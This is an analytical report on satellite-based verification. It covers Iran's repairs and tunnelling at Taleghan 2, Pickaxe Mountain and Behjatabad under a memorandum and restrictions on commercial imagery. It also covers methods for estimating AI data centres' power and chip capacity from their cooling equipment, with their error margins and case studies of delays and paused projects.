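The strongest evidence of rebuilding comes from Taleghan 2, a building in the Parchin military complex about 30 km south-east of Tehran. Western intelligence agencies have suggested that Iran ran tests there relevant to detonating a nuclear bomb, as part of a secret weapons project that ended in 2003. Such tests use conventional explosives, and the site is not an enrichment plant or reactor.

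Israel bombed an alleged former nuclear weapons site in Iran in October 2024, and Iran rebuilt it. For a time a temporary cover hid the work completely, as an image in a report by the Institute for Science and International Security shows. After the cover came off, images from the autumn of 2025 showed a cylinder about 36 m long, which the Institute thought might be a vessel for containing explosions. The Institute acknowledged that images alone could not settle the vessel's purpose, according to Iran International's *Iran resumes building at alleged former nuclear weapons site* (2025). A metal roof was visible in November, and by 16 February 2026 a concrete shell hid the building, according to Aaj News' *Satellite images show Iran repairing and fortifying sites amid US tensions* (2026). The best view of the inside therefore lasted only a few weeks, in a project that took over a year.

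Israel bombed the site again around mid-March 2026, leaving three holes above the underground chamber. A second raid, between 24 March and 1 April, destroyed the headquarters building nearby. The Indian Express describes five later images, which the Institute analysed with CNN. The memorandum was signed between the dates of the first two images.

| Image (2026) | What it shows |
|---|---|
| 12 June | Loose dirt covers the three holes. A well-used path leads to the southern entrance, the only one still usable. |
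| 18 June | Several trucks and a large crane stand outside. Crews are clearing the remains of the headquarters building. |
| 20 June | Crews have cleared rubble from the ground around the complex. |
| 22 June | Crews have dug around the holes and put screens over them. Fresh concrete reinforces the south-east corner. |
| 7 July | The screens are gone and a crane stands over the holes. Workers appear to be laying a steel mesh across them. |

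The Institute concluded that Iran had moved from assessing damage and clearing debris to permanent repair. The concrete and steel are much stronger evidence of this than the earlier work. The dirt in the first image could have been a stopgap to keep out rain or block the view inside, and clearing rubble would be consistent with salvage or even demolition. But builders put steel mesh in a concrete slab so that it can carry a load and resist cracking, which would be unnecessary for a hole they meant only to cover. The crews were also strengthening a corner as well as plugging the holes. The interpretation rests on the sequence of images, in which each stage prepares for the next.

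An image from 13 September supported this. Fabian (2026), in *Satellite images show Iran rapidly working to rebuild nuclear site*, reports the Institute's finding that concrete caps now closed the holes and that crews had built an additional concrete apron to protect against blast. Cranes, bulldozers and concrete mixers were at work around the site. A large tarpaulin hid the work directly above the chamber.

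The images show repairs, but it is less certain whether these broke the memorandum. Iran denies seeking nuclear weapons, and if that is true, a chamber for conventional explosives on a military base would not be part of its nuclear programme. The path and the dirt show that some work began before the memorandum was signed, so Iran could also claim to be continuing earlier work. Outlook's *Is Iran Rebuilding Its Nuclear Programme After US Strikes* makes the narrower point that the images do not prove Iran has resumed weapons work.

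Some of these defences are stronger than others. Given the building's history, a government that had accepted limits on its nuclear programme and wanted to be believed would have had reason to leave it alone, or at least to explain the repairs. The work also expanded quickly after 17 June, from a covering of dirt to cranes and reinforced concrete in three weeks, which makes it harder to believe that Iran was only carrying on as before. But the promise not to develop weapons concerns what Iran does inside the chamber, and the repaired roof is evidence that Iran wants the chamber back but little evidence of how Iran will use it.

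The September image shows more construction than the June and July images, but it is weaker evidence of a breach. By the time The Indian Express published its account, Trump had ordered new strikes and called the ceasefire essentially "over", so neither side could easily hold the other to the status quo.

### Pickaxe Mountain

Pickaxe Mountain, or Kuh-e Kolang Gaz La, is a granite peak 2 km south of the Natanz enrichment plant. After an explosion wrecked a centrifuge workshop at Natanz in 2020, the head of Iran's nuclear programme announced that Iran would build a replacement underground. Iran has been tunnelling at Pickaxe Mountain since then. The IAEA has asked for information and access, but Iran has reportedly never replied.

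The most thorough public study is *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (2026), by Joseph Rodgers and Douglas Comstock of the Center for Strategic and International Studies. They compared six years of Sentinel-1 radar images with optical images from Sentinel-2, and followed five points on the site and the roads between them. They checked the result against two commercial images, one taken by Airbus on 9 July 2026 and the other by Satellogic on 9 August.

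Combining data from the two satellites lets an analyst distinguish kinds of work that might look alike in data from either one alone. Digging and road-building expose soil, while laying concrete or running heavy traffic over an existing road strengthens the radar echo without exposing more soil.

Rodgers and Comstock found three periods of activity. Heavy construction from 2020 to April 2024 exposed a lot of new soil. Much less changed from then until January 2026, apart from a burst of work in late 2025. Since January 2026, the radar echoes have strengthened along every road at once while the area of bare soil has shrunk. The July image showed that these changes came from crews surfacing roads with concrete, raising and hardening the tunnel entrances, and flattening or removing heaps of spoil. Rodgers and Comstock infer that the builders have moved from digging to fitting out the inside.

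The inference is plausible, since builders seldom pave the road that carries the heaviest digging traffic until the digging is done. But all the evidence for what is happening inside comes from outside. The same signs would appear if Iran had finished strengthening the entrances against an attack and left the halls empty, and Trump's threats gave it good reason to strengthen them.

Analysts can use the heaps of spoil outside a tunnel to estimate how much space crews have dug underground, but not its shape. They outline each heap in a sharp image, estimate its height and calculate its volume. Suppose the heaps contain 54,000 cubic metres, and broken rock takes up 50% more space than solid rock. The crews have then dug out 36,000 cubic metres. That could be 1 km of tunnel 6 m wide and 6 m high, which would suit storage, or a single hall 120 m long, 20 m wide and 15 m high, which would have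 roughly the floor area of the centrifuge hall North Korea built at Yongbyon in 2025.

Spoil is even less useful for estimating depth. Some published estimates put the halls at Pickaxe 80 to 100 m down. Rodgers and Comstock object that these rest on the quantity of spoil, which would be about the same whether the tunnels ran level, upwards or downwards. An error in depth could matter a great deal, because the heaviest American bunker-busting bomb reportedly penetrates about 60 m. Spoil was also removed in 2026, so analysts who measure the heaps now will underestimate the excavation unless they also use earlier images that show the heaps at their largest.

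Rodgers and Comstock think the site is most likely to be the centrifuge workshop Iran announced, an additional enrichment plant, or a replacement for the uranium conversion and uranium metal laboratories Iran lost at Isfahan. Israeli intelligence reportedly told the United States that Iran had moved centrifuges into the mountain in the autumn of 2025. Rodgers and Comstock could neither support nor refute this. They doubt that Iran is enriching uranium there yet, because construction continues, security inside the site has not tightened, and they saw only construction vehicles.

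The Institute for Science and International Security has worried that Iran took uranium or equipment into the mountain before the American strikes of June 2025. Its update on the site cites an image from 18 June 2025 that shows a truck leaving the tunnel area at about nine in the morning. A single truck at a busy building site adds very little to the suspicion. But one or two trucks could have carried the entire stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, so such a transfer would be hard to distinguish from ordinary site traffic.

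The memorandum is no easier to apply here than at Taleghan 2. Rodgers and Comstock report that construction "continued at a high rate" while the memorandum was in force. That was a breach on the stricter reading of the status quo, because each week brought the site closer to use, but not on the looser reading, because Iran was doing the same work in June and July that it had done since January.

When a reporter asked Pezeshkian about the construction in September 2025, he replied that satellite images could not show what was happening at the site and that inspectors should go and see. He was right about the images, but his government was keeping the inspectors out. It could have ended the uncertainty by opening the tunnels, as North Korea did at Kumchang-ri.

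News reports have sometimes described the site with more certainty than the evidence supports. *Satellite images reveal surge in building activity at Iranian nuclear site* (Gooch, 2026) opens by saying that the IAEA had reported nuclear activity at Pickaxe, but later says the agency told Bloomberg only that there was activity. Fabian reports that Grossi described construction. The difference in wording mattered at a time when Trump was threatening to hit Iran "very hard" if it worked on the site.

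### A new tunnel complex at Behjatabad

In late November 2026 the Institute publicised another mountain site, near Behjatabad, halfway between Pickaxe and Isfahan. Independent analyst Ben Tzion Macales had spotted it first. Lebanon24's *صور فضائية تكشف تحصينات سرية.. إيران تسرّع بناء منشأة غامضة!* (2026) reproduces the Institute's chronology, which Vantor compiled from old Sentinel-2 images. Crews began clearing ground between 7 and 12 December 2025 and had started a road by 11 January. Work on the first tunnel area had begun by 3 April, a spoil heap had appeared by 28 April, and a second tunnel area followed on 12 June.

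These images were free to download, but the site went unreported for almost a year. As at Al Kibar, the coarse images helped date the work only after someone had found the site. The planned security perimeter encloses about 50 square kilometres, or half a million pixels, but most of that area is untouched mountainside.

Nobody outside Iran has established what the site is for. The Institute thinks a military purpose such as missiles is possible and says it cannot rule out a nuclear one. Sam Lair of the Foreign Policy Research Institute told Cook (2026), in *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat*, that its location and entrances resembled those of Iran's missile bases, though he thought it too early to be sure. His comparison is better evidence than the site's position midway between two nuclear centres, which could easily be chance. Iran has many tunnel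 complexes, and most of the known ones hold missiles or other weapons. If Behjatabad is a missile base, the memorandum did not forbid it.

### The IAEA's position

Grossi said in October 2026 that there was no indication Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the nuclear facilities damaged in either year's strikes, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026). This seems to contradict the images of Taleghan 2, but the two can be reconciled. The IAEA deals mainly with declared plants that handle nuclear material, such as Natanz and Fordow, whereas Taleghan 2 is a military explosives site. Nobody had bombed Pickaxe, so work there would not count as repairing damage. Iran could therefore be described as rebuilding its suspected weapons programme even if it had not repaired the damaged enrichment plants.

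The IAEA is much less reassuring about material. In a report of 13 November, summarised in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, it said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared nuclear material from peaceful use. The agency lacked the information to tell, and did not accuse Iran of diversion. Its figure of 440.9 kg of uranium is now about 18 months old. Satellites cannot update it, because the uranium would fit in a small room and gives off no heat or vapour they could detect.

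Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station from 12 to 15 September. According to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026), Bushehr runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5 per cent, so they learned nothing there about the bombed sites. That month the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for non-compliance, the first such referral in 20 years. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that Grossi asked the council in October for immediate access. In November he proposed "gradual, technical steps" that would let inspectors return.

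Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said in mid-November that inspectors could not visit the damaged sites until the war had ended for good and the United States had met Iran's demands. *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the state outlet Press TV, reports that Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, argued at the IAEA board on 19 November that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring reversed cause and effect. Iran does have a grievance, since the bombing stopped the inspections and the IAEA itself calls the situation unprecedented, but Iran could still tell the agency where its uranium is and has not done so. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Tehran of "stonewalling" at the same meeting. At the start of December neither inspections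 nor a final deal was in sight, and American and Iranian forces had exchanged fire in the Gulf only weeks earlier.

### Who could buy the pictures

With no inspectors on the ground, the public depended on commercial satellite images, and in 2026 the companies that sell them withheld many. In early March, Planet Labs began delaying new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones by four days. A week later it widened the area to include all of Iran and extended the delay to two weeks. Planet said it wanted to keep adversaries from using the images to target allied personnel and civilians, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*. It said the decision was its own. Vantor also limited who could order new images or buy old ones over parts of the region, and said no government had told it to. Both companies hold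 US government contracts, according to CBS News' *Satellite companies curb access to Mideast imagery* (2026).

On 4 April Planet went further and said it would withhold images of Iran and the surrounding region indefinitely. Shakil (2026) reports that this time it cited a US government request that all suppliers do so. The cut-off covered images going back to early March, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Planet then released pictures case by case when it judged them critical to a mission or in the public interest, according to TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War*.

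Planet restored its Middle East service in early July, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026). On 30 November, Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) reported that the company was again limiting images at Washington's request, including those of Gaza and southern Lebanon.

A two-week delay in releasing images matters little for monitoring construction, and the repairs at Taleghan 2 would have been just as visible. An indefinite halt is more serious because it interrupts the frequent images that analysts use to date each stage of the work. Planet's spring halt covered the whole period from early March through the first weeks after the memorandum was signed. The Institute could still follow the repairs because Vantor kept supplying news organisations and CNN passed on the images of 22 June and 7 July, so the public evidence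 that Iran was rebuilding depended partly on Vantor's policy towards journalists.

Free images fill some of the gap. Internazionale's *Se si spengono i satelliti* (2026) describes how newsrooms and researchers turned to the European Copernicus programme, which runs the Sentinel satellites, and sometimes got from it what they would otherwise have bought. The radar study of Pickaxe and the chronology of Behjatabad are examples. However, the free images' 10 m resolution is too coarse to show a steel mesh over a bomb hole, so only the commercial images could distinguish a temporary repair at Taleghan 2 from a permanent one.

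The restrictions also gave one party to the memorandum influence over the public evidence about the other. The United States could accuse Iran using its own satellites, while outsiders who wanted to test the accusation needed images from companies whose largest customer was the US government. The open-source researcher Ollie Ballinger told Internazionale that this makes the companies very sensitive to pressure from Washington. The fear that Iran would use the images to target American soldiers was well founded, since Iran was attacking American bases in the region. But it applies much less to a tunnel site in central Iran than to an airfield in Kuwait, and the restrictions covered both.

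An expert interviewed in *'It probably will start a precedent'* (2026) worried that other governments would follow the American example. The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a plan to regulate the whole industry, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026). Kevin O'Connell, who has headed the US Office of Space Commerce, pointed out that China could easily supply images of the same places. If Iran can buy them there, the restrictions mainly hinder the researchers and reporters who were checking its promises. A future agreement could protect those checks by listing the sites it covers and requiring both governments to allow the sale of images of them.

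## Measuring AI data centres from above

Outsiders have little idea what Iran keeps in the tunnels at Pickaxe Mountain, but they can judge a large AI data centre more easily because its chips turn electricity into heat that the operator has to remove from the building. Researchers can count the cooling machines and estimate how much computing equipment the site could run. Since late 2025 they have published such estimates for dozens of sites, with enough checks to give a fair idea of the errors.

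### Why chips show up as heat

Analysts compare the specialised processors that train and run AI models in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify international AI agreements, puts the heat from 10,000 H100e at about 10 MW, or about 1 kW per H100, including its share of the surrounding equipment.

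The heat is also concentrated. Chips need to exchange data very quickly, so engineers pack them close together. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes the resulting power use per unit of volume as exceptionally high. Removing so much heat takes cooling equipment that usually extends onto the roof or the ground beside the building.

Small sites are much harder to recognise. Cooling towers and the largest chillers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW, according to *How to Catch a GPU*, so a group of them beside a building of 2,000 square metres would look unusual. But a site with 1,000 H100e would need only the kind of cooling found on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. Central chillers cool 3 per cent of commercial buildings in the United States, with 19 per cent of the floor space, so a chiller on a roof is almost no evidence of a data centre.

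### The equipment outside

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, runs the most detailed public database of large AI data centres. It covers 96 sites with a combined IT power (the electricity available to computing equipment) of 15.1 GW. Epoch AI estimates that the database includes a little under half of the world's AI computing capacity. Its *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment, backup generators and an electrical substation.

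The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, written by a trained imagery analyst, explains how to recognise this equipment and what can confuse an observer. The table combines the two accounts.

| Equipment | How it looks from above | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling towers | Large blocks in a row, each with a few fans several feet across | Air-cooled condensers can look much the same |
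| Air-cooled chillers | Box-shaped units with many small fans in a grid | Analysts need images of about 30 cm or sharper to count the fans |
| Water-cooled chillers | Usually nothing, because they stand indoors | The site may still need cooling towers outside |
| Backup generators | Rows of narrow boxes along the building, without fans | Their combined output can be far below the site's peak power |
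| Substation | A grey slab with transformers, steel frames and cables | It may stand inside a building, as in China and the UAE, or serve neighbours |

A big building with only lorries and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. Cooling and power equipment are much better evidence of computing, though they don't show that the computing is for AI. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* describes a thermal image of a large Bitcoin-mining site at Rockdale, Texas, where the biggest mine uses 700 MW. Bitcoin miners use processors that cannot train an AI model, but from above their sites show the same signs of heavy electricity use.

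Some of this equipment arrives after the roof has hidden the halls, which gives observers another chance to measure the data centre. At Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, for example, builders completed the roof of the second building in about March 2024. They had installed three cooling towers by late July and were finishing them in November.

### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI estimates a site's IT power from its cooling equipment. Its researchers collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and worked out how the heat a unit can remove depends on the number and diameter of its fans and on its floor area. They then use two formulas:

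IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting rather than computers. It lies between 1 and the peak power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the site's total power capacity divided by its IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for others unless it has better information.

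One building at Omaha shows how the calculation starts. It has seven cooling towers with two fans each, and each fan is 5.5 m across. From these dimensions, the model estimates a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. A permit document lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute. The industry usually counts 3 gallons a minute as one cooling-tower ton, which is 4,396 watts of heat. The permit therefore implies 48,160 tons, or 211.7 MW, which is within 1 per cent of the estimate from the image.

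Comparison with the permit is a good check on the fan model only. The permit states a flow of water, and converting that flow to heat assumes a standard value for how much the water cools in the tower. Epoch AI also tuned its model on reference data, so close agreement at a site it had already studied would be weaker evidence for the model than a correct prediction at a new one.

Cooling capacity can also overstate IT power. With an overhead between 1 and 1.2, applying the first formula to the towers alone turns 210.5 MW of cooling capacity into 175 to 210 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives each building an IT power of 79 MW, less than half as much. Google may have installed spare towers or sized them for the hottest and most humid days. The towers are therefore better treated as showing the most heat a building could shed.

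### From megawatts to chips

Further formulas convert IT power into computing capacity:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

H100e = number of chips × operations per second per chip ÷ 1.979 × 10¹⁵

The server overhead covers the processors, memory and networking that share a server with the AI chips. The IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers computing equipment outside those servers. For non-Nvidia chips, Epoch AI uses a combined figure of 1.74. The number in the last formula is how many 8-bit calculations an H100 can do per second.

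Suppose a site has an IT power of 100 MW and each of its chips draws 1 kW. With the combined overhead of 1.74, the site can power about 57,500 chips. If each does twice the work of an H100, the site has 115,000 H100e. An identical-looking site with the same number of older chips that only match the H100 would have half that.

Images rarely show which chips a site uses. Epoch AI infers the type from the site's owner and the chips that company was buying about three months before the site opened. It assumes that a Microsoft site ready by the second quarter of 2025 contains Nvidia's B200 chips, and that a Google site opening in early 2026 contains a mix of two generations of Google's own processors. Sometimes the owner reveals the number of chips. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes an Epoch AI note estimating that one site has 110,000 Nvidia chips in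 operation, based on how finished its turbines looked and on Elon Musk's tweets.

The estimates for Omaha show how much the chip type matters. Epoch AI puts each building at 79 MW. The first added 40,000 H100e when it opened in April 2024, and the third added 111,000 when it opened around the end of June 2026. Epoch AI expects a fifth to add about 400,000 in 2028, which would be about ten times as much computing as the first building for the same amount of electricity.

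A halt would need to track chip replacement as well as construction. If Google replaced the chips in the first building with the ones expected in the fifth, the site's computing capacity would rise by about 360,000 H100e without any new building, and possibly without any new cooling towers. More efficient chips also make small sites harder to identify. At the efficiency Epoch AI expects in the fifth building, 10,000 H100e would give off about 2 MW of heat instead of 10 MW, well below the level at which cooling towers make economic sense.

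### The sceptics of 2024

In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who research computing power and AI policy, argued that satellite images would be of limited use for tracking the spread of AI computing. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they thought it was difficult to tell the number of chips, the type of chip or the power consumption from an image. In its own study, the federation accepts that satellites cannot see chips or other indoor hardware, but argues that they can still provide an independent check on visible infrastructure and construction progress, and support broad estimates of a site's capacity.

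Later evidence has supported the reply on power. Epoch AI launched its database in November 2025 with 13 American sites, and its estimates for large sites with outdoor cooling have usually been close to the other available figures. Heim and Pilz's point about chip type still stands, because Epoch AI gets that information from sales and ownership records to supplement the images. Their concern about the number of chips is only partly answered, because the number can be calculated from the power only if the assumed chip type is right.

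The federation's analyst also suggests that images of the foundations, taken before the roof goes on, may show how many rows of racks (the cabinets that hold the servers) the builders have planned for. This would give a rough count independent of the cooling, though the study does not test the idea.

### How far off the estimates are

Cooling specifications suggest that a unit's true capacity could be half or twice what Epoch AI's model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it, but in practice the errors have been smaller. In the two cases where Epoch AI found the actual cooling capacity, its estimates were nearly exact. Where it had another reference, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, its estimates were 77 to 118 per cent of the reference value. Allowing for the tuning, Epoch AI expects 80 per cent of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the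 true value.

If the estimate for a site is 100 MW, the true figure should therefore lie between about 71 and 140 MW four times in five. This range is narrow enough to distinguish a 100 MW site from a 1 GW site, but too wide to show whether a company has exceeded a limit by 20%. Errors partly cancel when analysts add up estimates for many sites, but an error in the cooling model would shift all the estimates in the same direction.

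Measuring growth at one site should be more reliable than measuring its size. If an analyst has the wrong capacity for a cooling unit, the error is the same in the earlier and later images, so going from 20 units to 24 of the same kind still adds a fifth to cooling capacity. Checking a halt depends mostly on such comparisons, so it does not require an exact figure in megawatts.

The largest published mistake came from misidentifying the cooling equipment. When Epoch AI first analysed Fairwater, Microsoft's data centre at Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 GW. Cooling towers evaporate water, so they remove much more heat per fan than air-cooled condensers, which only blow air past pipes. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now puts the building's IT power at 369 MW, so the first estimate was three to four times too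 high. The researchers noticed the mistake because 1.5 GW was unrealistic for a building of that size, but they might have missed one half as large.

Other evidence helps to catch such errors. For the data centre at Abilene, Texas, which Oracle runs for OpenAI, Epoch AI had six figures for the power of each building, some from company reports and others from its own models of the cooling and chips. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI chose 147 MW. In the United States, data centres normally need an air quality permit because their backup generators burn diesel. The permit gives the number and size of the generators, and often includes blueprints and the number of buildings planned. Generator capacity used to be a fair guide to a site's peak power, but a growing number of the largest sites have generator capacity far below their peak power.

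The cooling method fails where there is no obvious cooling equipment to count. Amazon's standard data centre building has no visible fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI leaves such buildings out of its cooling model and expects the design to become less practical as chips pack more power into the same space. That is plausible, but a builder who wanted to avoid attention might accept the extra cost.

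### Whether the machines are running

A finished building with all its cooling equipment may still be empty. *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* (2026), by SynMax, which sells satellite-based data on energy projects, describes a 300 MW campus that Nebius, a company that rents out AI computing, is building in Vineland, New Jersey. Industry reports listed the first 50 MW unit as operational since October 2025 and the second, also 50 MW, since February 2026. SynMax flew a drone with a thermal camera over the site on 9 March 2026. The first unit looked complete, but its rooftop cooling equipment was uniformly cold. At the second, workers were still putting up steel columns and wall panels.

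An ordinary image would have shown that the claim about the second unit was false, but not the claim about the first. An analyst counting cooling units would have credited the first building with its full 50 MW. That overcount would be serious for a limit on computing but would matter little for a ban on construction, since the building existed either way.

A sharp image sometimes shows whether fans are turning. The satellite records different colours at slightly different moments, so a moving blade leaves coloured fringes. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Chester VA* relies on these fringes as evidence that a building in Virginia is operating. Thermal satellites could show more. HotSat-2, launched on 30 March 2026, has a resolution of up to 3.5 m, enough to distinguish warm roofs and cooling yards from their surroundings. Electricity records are another check, because a data centre draws a high, nearly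 constant load, whereas an office or shop uses much less at night.

Epoch AI estimates that an operating data centre's average power consumption is typically 60 to 80 per cent of its capacity because of idle time and maintenance. If a site appeared to be running a third below its estimated capacity, its operator could be complying with a limit or repairing equipment, or the site's usage could be normal.

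### Steelwork in Ajman and turbines in Memphis

The Federation of American Scientists used satellite images to check what two companies had said or agreed to. In October 2024, the Emirati data centre company Khazna announced that it had broken ground on a 100 MW site in the emirate of Ajman. The planned footprint of 100,000 square metres covers about 1,000 pixels in a free Sentinel-2 image. An image from the day before the announcement shows the outline of the site and a dark line that later proved to be a new road, so the claim was accurate.

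On 21 April 2025 Khazna said that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows that builders had not finished laying the foundations. Later images make it very unlikely that crews put up the frame in the 18 days between. On 28 May and 10 June, builders were still laying pale slabs, probably concrete, over the foundation layer. On 22 August the steel was nearly complete, but the eastern end of the building was still bare. Taken literally, the claim was at least four months early.

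According to the study, Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", such as steel that a supplier had made but nobody had yet put up. Khazna's timetable had also slipped. In October 2024 it promised to be operating by the third quarter of 2025, but in April 2025 it gave December 2026 for the first phase. The images fitted the later date. They were all free, and would have been enough to monitor a promise about how far construction had gone.

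The other case concerns Colossus, the data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, that Musk's company xAI built to train its models. By the federation's account, xAI received permission in 2024 for 15 temporary gas turbines to generate electricity there. Aerial photographs from a flight commissioned by opponents showed that there were 35 by April 2025. One of the photographs, dated 31 March, is credited to a flight for the Southern Environmental Law Center. After public complaints xAI began removing turbines, and by July it had approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from 19 October 2025 shows 12.

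According to the study, a satellite image could also have revealed the original excess. That is probably right, since the October image was sharp enough to count turbines. But an aircraft can photograph a site from the side and in much finer detail, which makes it easier to distinguish machines standing close together. The aircraft needs access to the airspace, though, which an environmental group can get in Tennessee but a foreign government usually cannot get over a rival's territory.

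The study treats the October image as proof that xAI was keeping to its allowance. The image is good evidence of the number of turbines on that date, because the analyst would have had to miss more than three for the total to exceed 15. It does not show which turbines were running or what happened in the months between the two counts. The case still comes closer to verification than anything else in the study, because it had a written limit on large outdoor objects, a count that exceeded the limit, a complaint and a second count.

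Colossus also shows how well an observer can estimate power capacity from substations. In July 2024 the local utility published a satellite image that labelled one substation with a future capacity of 150 MW. A later image showed another substation of about the same size, from which the study inferred a similar capacity. The utility's announcement that xAI would receive an additional 150 MW supports that inference. Epoch AI's estimates for the whole site ranged more widely, from 200 to 500 MW, around a published figure of 300 MW.

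### Late, paused or stopped

In the spring of 2026 the Financial Times reported SynMax's estimate that about 40 per cent of American data centre projects due that year were at risk of finishing more than three months late. SynMax based this forecast on satellite images of land clearing and foundations, which it compared with permits, company statements and interviews. In July, Patrizio (2026) reported in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* that up to half of the year's planned capacity could be late.

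Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* describes two sites linked to OpenAI. The one in Shackelford County, Texas, was planned to have ten buildings and 1.4 GW of capacity, due in the second half of 2026. By early April crews had cleared six plots, but only one showed signs of building. SynMax thought one building might be ready by the end of the year, but that 2027 was more realistic. At the 1.2 GW site in Milam County, images showed one building under construction.

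The companies denied being late. OpenAI said its build-out was "on schedule", Oracle said that each of its data centres for OpenAI was "moving forward on time", and SB Energy, the developer in Milam County, said the same of its project. The images suggest that the full Shackelford campus is unlikely to open in 2026. At Abilene, where crews worked around the clock, the first 200 MW took 13 months from the start of work on the buildings, according to Cleanview's *The World's Largest Planned Data Center Is Running Into Trouble* (2026). At that pace, buildings not yet begun in April 2026 would open in May 2027 at the earliest. The denials could be true if the companies were measuring against a private schedule or meant only the first building.

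The images could show how slow the work was but not why. Construction executives blamed a shortage of electricians and pipe fitters, and utilities were struggling to supply enough power. Nobody had promised to stop building. From above, a site whose owner was trying to build faster would have looked much the same as one whose owner had quietly decided to slow down.

Cleanview, which sells a satellite tracker of planned data centres, followed a project near Amarillo, Texas, that had stopped almost entirely. Fermi America raised $746 million in October 2025 to build what it called the world's largest data centre there. In February 2026, after rumours of layoffs, its chief executive said the company had temporarily paused construction and was waiting for an air permit. The permit arrived that month. In April the site looked essentially the same as in February, and no building had begun.

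Here the images did help to test Fermi's stated reason, because work had not resumed after the obstacle was gone. The company's dealings with investors revealed the actual cause. Its prospective tenant had withdrawn in December, and on 30 March its finance chief said it would not put significant money into construction until it had another. The chief executive left on 17 April. An observer with only the images would have known that Fermi's explanation was incomplete, but not whether the company had run out of money, changed its plans or given up.

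In January 2025 Microsoft stopped early work at Fairwater on a 900-acre area intended for the campus's second phase. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Microsoft pauses construction on parts of Mount Pleasant site again* reported that the work had restarted and then stopped again by March. Microsoft said in January that it was reconsidering the scope and design after recent changes in technology. It also said that the first phase remained "fully on track". The pause did not breach Microsoft's agreement with the village, which gave the company until July 2030 to start a second phase.

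At the time there were good reasons to suspect that Microsoft was cutting back on data centres. The investment bank TD Cowen reported in February 2025 that Microsoft had cancelled at least two leases with other data centre operators and might have more capacity than it needed. In April, O'Brien (2025), in *Microsoft is shelving plans for a $1 billion Ohio AI data center*, reported that Microsoft was "slowing or pausing" some construction elsewhere too. Images of idle ground in Wisconsin would have fitted these reports.

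Later that year, in *Made in Wisconsin*, Microsoft committed another $4 billion to a second data centre of similar size. The construction log in Microsoft's *Mount Pleasant datacenter project update* records that a contractor started work on the second phase on 1 November 2025, and by March 2026 crews were also moving earth for a third. By mid-May 2026, images showed that crews had regraded part of the site for a new design with nine buildings. Epoch AI expects the whole campus to reach 2,263 MW of IT power in 2028, about six times its current level. The new grading supports Microsoft's explanation that it had paused to redesign the site, but this evidence appeared more than a year after the pause began.

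The Fairwater pause also disrupted forecasts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast that the first phase would open in March 2026 and the entire site would be running by September 2027. The first phase opened on 16 April 2026, about a month late. Epoch AI now expects the last buildings, which follow a different plan, to open in May 2028, eight months later than its original forecast. Images are a good basis for predicting when a building under construction will open, but they cannot show what a company will decide to build next.

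Work that has started usually continues. SynMax reports only one cancellation so far, a 150 MW solar farm, among 136 GW of projects where it had detected land clearing. Most of these projects are apparently power plants. The cancellation count would leave out stalled projects that nobody has formally cancelled, so it overstates how many will finish. Still, the figure means that an idle site is much more likely to be paused than abandoned.

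Observers could verify a government-ordered halt more reliably by watching many sites than by watching one. Suppose 20 sites are under construction, and each has a one in ten chance of standing idle in any month for ordinary reasons. If those reasons were unrelated, five or more sites would be idle at once only about 4 per cent of the time, and all 20 practically never. Work stopping at every site within a few weeks of an order would then be strong evidence that the order had caused it. But ordinary delays often share a cause, such as a shortage of transformers or skilled workers, so many sites could also slow down together without any order.

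New steel or another row of chillers would contradict a claim that work had stopped only if the claim covered that building. When Microsoft paused the second phase of Fairwater in 2025, work on the first phase continued next door. The company could truthfully have said that it had halted the second phase, but not that it had halted construction at Mount Pleasant.

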